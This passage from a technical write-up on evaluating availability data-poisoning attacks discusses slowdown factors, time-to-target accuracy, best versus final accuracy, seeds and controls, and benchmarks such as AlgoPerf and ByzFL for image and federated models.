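| Poison in each batch | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal | "Little is enough" |
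|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 (4) | 67.1 (4) | 67.1 (4) |
| 1% | 66.4 (5) | 66.4 (5) | 66.3 (6) |
| 5% | 66.5 (7) | 65.3 (7) | 66.3 (7) |
| 10% | 63.6 (19) | 63.9 (14) | 65.7 (10) |
| 20% | 61.2 (34) | 62.5 (17) | 62.1 (22) |

When 20% of each batch is poison generated by gradient ascent, an owner who keeps the best checkpoint gets a model that is 5.9 percentage points less accurate. That is a mild loss of accuracy, given that random guessing would score 10%. The delay is severe, because the owner reaches the best checkpoint at epoch 34 instead of epoch 4, or 8.5 times as late. Computation increases even more because the attacker adds the poison to each clean batch. A 20% share makes every batch 25% larger, so 34 poisoned epochs process as many examples as 42.5 clean ones.

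However, the epoch of best accuracy is an awkward measure of learning speed. The clean network peaked very early, presumably because it then began to overfit. Poison that only delayed overfitting would also make the peak later, even if the network reached every level of accuracy as quickly as before. And if an attack ruined a network in its second epoch, its best epoch would be the first, so it would seem to have learned faster than the clean network.

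A fixed target avoids both problems, and the slowdown factor can be roughly estimated from the table. If each entry is typical of a single run, the poisoned network first reached 61.2% at epoch 34, while the clean one had passed it by epoch 4, so the slowdown factor at 61.2% is at least 8.5. The poisoned network never reached 67.1% in the 50 epochs, so the factor at that target is infinite over that period. At 50% it could be close to 1, but checking this would require the full accuracy curves. The poisoned run did not improve in its last 16 epochs, so longer training would probably not have recovered all of the lost accuracy, at least with those training settings.

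### Two invented learning curves

The following invented curves show accuracy, in per cent, for two training runs. In one, the attack disrupts learning in the early epochs and the model then recovers. In the other, the model learns normally until its accuracy collapses late in training.

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
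| Slow start | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 78 | 78 |
| Late collapse | 60 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 10 |

Three measures give these results:

| Measure | Slow start | Late collapse | More harmful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 78 | 10 | Late collapse |
| Average accuracy gap | 29 | 11 | Slow start |
| Epochs to reach 75% (clean: 3) | 8 | 3 | Slow start |

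The average gap also depends on when the experiment ends. If both runs stayed at their final accuracy, the slow start would add 2 points to its total gap each epoch, and the late collapse would add 70. After three more epochs, the late collapse would have the larger average gap.

The online attacks of Zhang and colleagues show a similar reversal. The attackers that plan ahead make their large alterations early, so if the experiment had stopped after 50 rounds, they would have looked worse than no attack on several tasks, at least by a measure that includes the penalty for altering data.

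### Best accuracy and final accuracy

The ranking of published attacks can also depend on when accuracy is measured. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, trained ResNet-18 networks for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 25 kinds of poison. Final accuracy was 8.15% with targeted adversarial noise and 32.83% with error-minimising noise. But the network trained on adversarial noise had reached 57.3% at epoch 8, while the other never got above 33.77%. Adversarial noise is therefore a much stronger attack than error-minimising noise if the owner always uses the last model, but a much weaker one if the owner stops training early.

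For this reason, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recommend judging poison by the model's peak accuracy. They take the peak on the test set itself, which slightly overstates the model's accuracy. Choosing the checkpoint on validation data and then scoring it on separate test data avoids this bias.

They also recorded the first epoch at which the training loss fell below 0.5. Poisons that networks fitted sooner tended to leave a lower peak accuracy. A score based on how long the recorded loss takes to fall would therefore rank these attacks in the wrong order, because the most harmful ones would appear to speed up training. The time taken to reach a target is a useful measure of damage only if the target is accuracy or loss on clean data.

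### Choosing the target

Optimiser benchmarks have long measured the time taken to reach a target, and their results can depend heavily on which target is chosen. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports results from AlgoPerf, which times training methods on nine tasks. Making every target 12% easier moved the optimiser Muon from sixth place to first. A 10% easier target cut a baseline method's training time to about 5% of the original for predicting advertising clicks, but only to about 75% for language modelling. A study of poisoning should therefore report the slowdown at several targets, or plot $S(a)$ against $a$.

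Very low targets also give noisy results. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes another timing benchmark, reports that accuracy varies much more between runs early in training, and sets its targets high enough to avoid most of this noise. But poisoning may prevent every attacked run from reaching a high target.

Measured damage also depends on whether we count training steps or time. Filtering the data or comparing gradients makes each step slower, so a defence can reduce the number of steps needed to reach the target and still increase the time. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that methods with slower steps scored slightly better when the researchers counted steps instead of time.

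### Controls for a sound study

The held-out data has to be clean, or a model that has learned the poisoner's shortcut will look accurate. The comparison run should use the same starting weights and data order as the attacked run where possible. If the attacker overwrites clean data, some of the harm comes from having fewer clean examples, and a run that leaves out the overwritten examples shows how much.

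Damage should be measured over several seeds, because the final accuracy from one run can mislead. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) used one fixed seed and found that a linear support vector machine lost 6.6 points of accuracy with 10% of its labels flipped, but 6.0 with 20% flipped. With 2,000 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point, so the difference may be due to chance.

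*Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) found that the time to reach a target accuracy varied by less than 14% between repeated runs with fixed settings, mostly because the number of epochs varied. Variation of that size could not explain an 8.5-fold delay. A peak at epoch 5 instead of epoch 4 is harder to interpret, and testing the model several times per epoch would help.

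Measuring damage by counting divergent runs requires even more seeds. Suppose 3 of 20 noisy runs diverge, as in one of the earlier experiments with noisy text, and none of 20 clean runs do. If noisy and clean runs were equally likely to diverge, all three divergent runs would still be noisy ones about 12% of the time.

The way a study combines its runs can also hide failures. MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs and averages the rest, which is sensible for comparing hardware. But if poison made one run in five diverge, this rule would drop the diverged run. Averaging only the runs that reach the target would also exclude it.

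Optimised poison should do more harm than the same number of random label flips or random images. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi made this comparison at 1% poison with plain gradient descent, using images of uniform random noise. Their table of Adam results doesn't include this baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the delay at 20% poison came from the attack's design and how much from filling a fifth of every batch with useless images.

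In the same experiments, the learning rate stayed at the value that worked best without poison. This fairly tests the harm to an owner who suspects nothing, but an owner who sees training stall will probably try another rate. In the earlier regression with one point moved to $x = 15$, halving the learning rate changes the factor per step from −1.34 to −0.17, so training converges quickly instead of diverging. A study should report results with both the original and the retuned rate, and count the computation spent on tuning.

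The clean run needs as much tuning as the attacked one. *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2026) follows a good procedure. It tests six candidate settings for each defence on a clean run and two kinds of attack, using a seed reserved for tuning. It then keeps the chosen settings fixed for the main comparison, which uses 20 other seeds and includes an attack not used in tuning.

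The training run should be long enough to show whether poisoning delays learning or prevents it. If clean training takes 4 epochs to reach the target, a 50-epoch run can't distinguish a 13-fold delay from permanent failure. If the poisoned network hasn't reached the target by then, the result should be reported as "more than 50 epochs". The learning-rate schedule should be stretched too. If the rate falls by a factor of ten at epoch 50, a delayed network may still be far from the target when its steps become tiny, and it may then fail to reach a target it would have reached under a longer schedule.

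No finite run can prove that a model will never recover. Continuing training from the last poisoned checkpoint on clean data is a useful further test. If accuracy returns quickly, the poison held back training only while it was present. If it doesn't, the attack has probably put the network in a state that is hard to escape, such as one with many dead units.

### Is there a standard for slowdown?

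There appears to be no general scale for comparing data poisoning attacks on different models. Two papers treat extra training computation as the damage, but neither offers such a scale. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, describes an attack that adds ambiguous examples so that a model needs more epochs to reach the desired accuracy. *Poison-splat* (2024) presents an attack that increases the computation needed for 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of building a three-dimensional scene from photographs.

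Benchmarks for poisoning mostly measure accuracy. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes APBench, a benchmark for availability attacks with standard noise limits and training settings, and recommends training on the poisoned data and then testing on clean data. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, a library for testing federated learning, score a defence by its best accuracy during training under the worst of the chosen attacks:

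$$\min_{\text{attacks}}\;\max_{e}\; A_{\text{attack},e}$$

A defence that reaches 80% accuracy in round 10 gets the same score as one that takes 1,000 rounds. *ByzFL* also plots accuracy over time, so it already has the data needed to score slowdown. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls for common metrics and suggests success rate, stealth, loss of robustness and computational overhead, but not time to a given accuracy.

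Two other evaluation papers apply only indirectly, because they study backdoor or targeted attacks. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) found that results depend heavily on the test set-up. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) warns that an average success rate mixes easy targets with hard ones. An average slowdown can similarly mix runs that lose a few epochs with runs that never learn.

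AlgoPerf's scoring method could be adapted to keep these apart. For each optimiser, it plots the share of tasks on which training reaches the target within a given multiple of the fastest time. For poisoning, the corresponding curve would be

$$F(s) = \text{share of attacked runs with } \tau_{\text{attack}}(a) \le s\,\tau_{\text{clean}}(a)$$

If an attack made every run take 8.5 times as long, $F$ would jump from 0 to 1 at $s = 8.5$. If it made three out of four runs diverge and left the fourth unharmed, $F$ would reach 0.25 at $s = 1$ and stay there.
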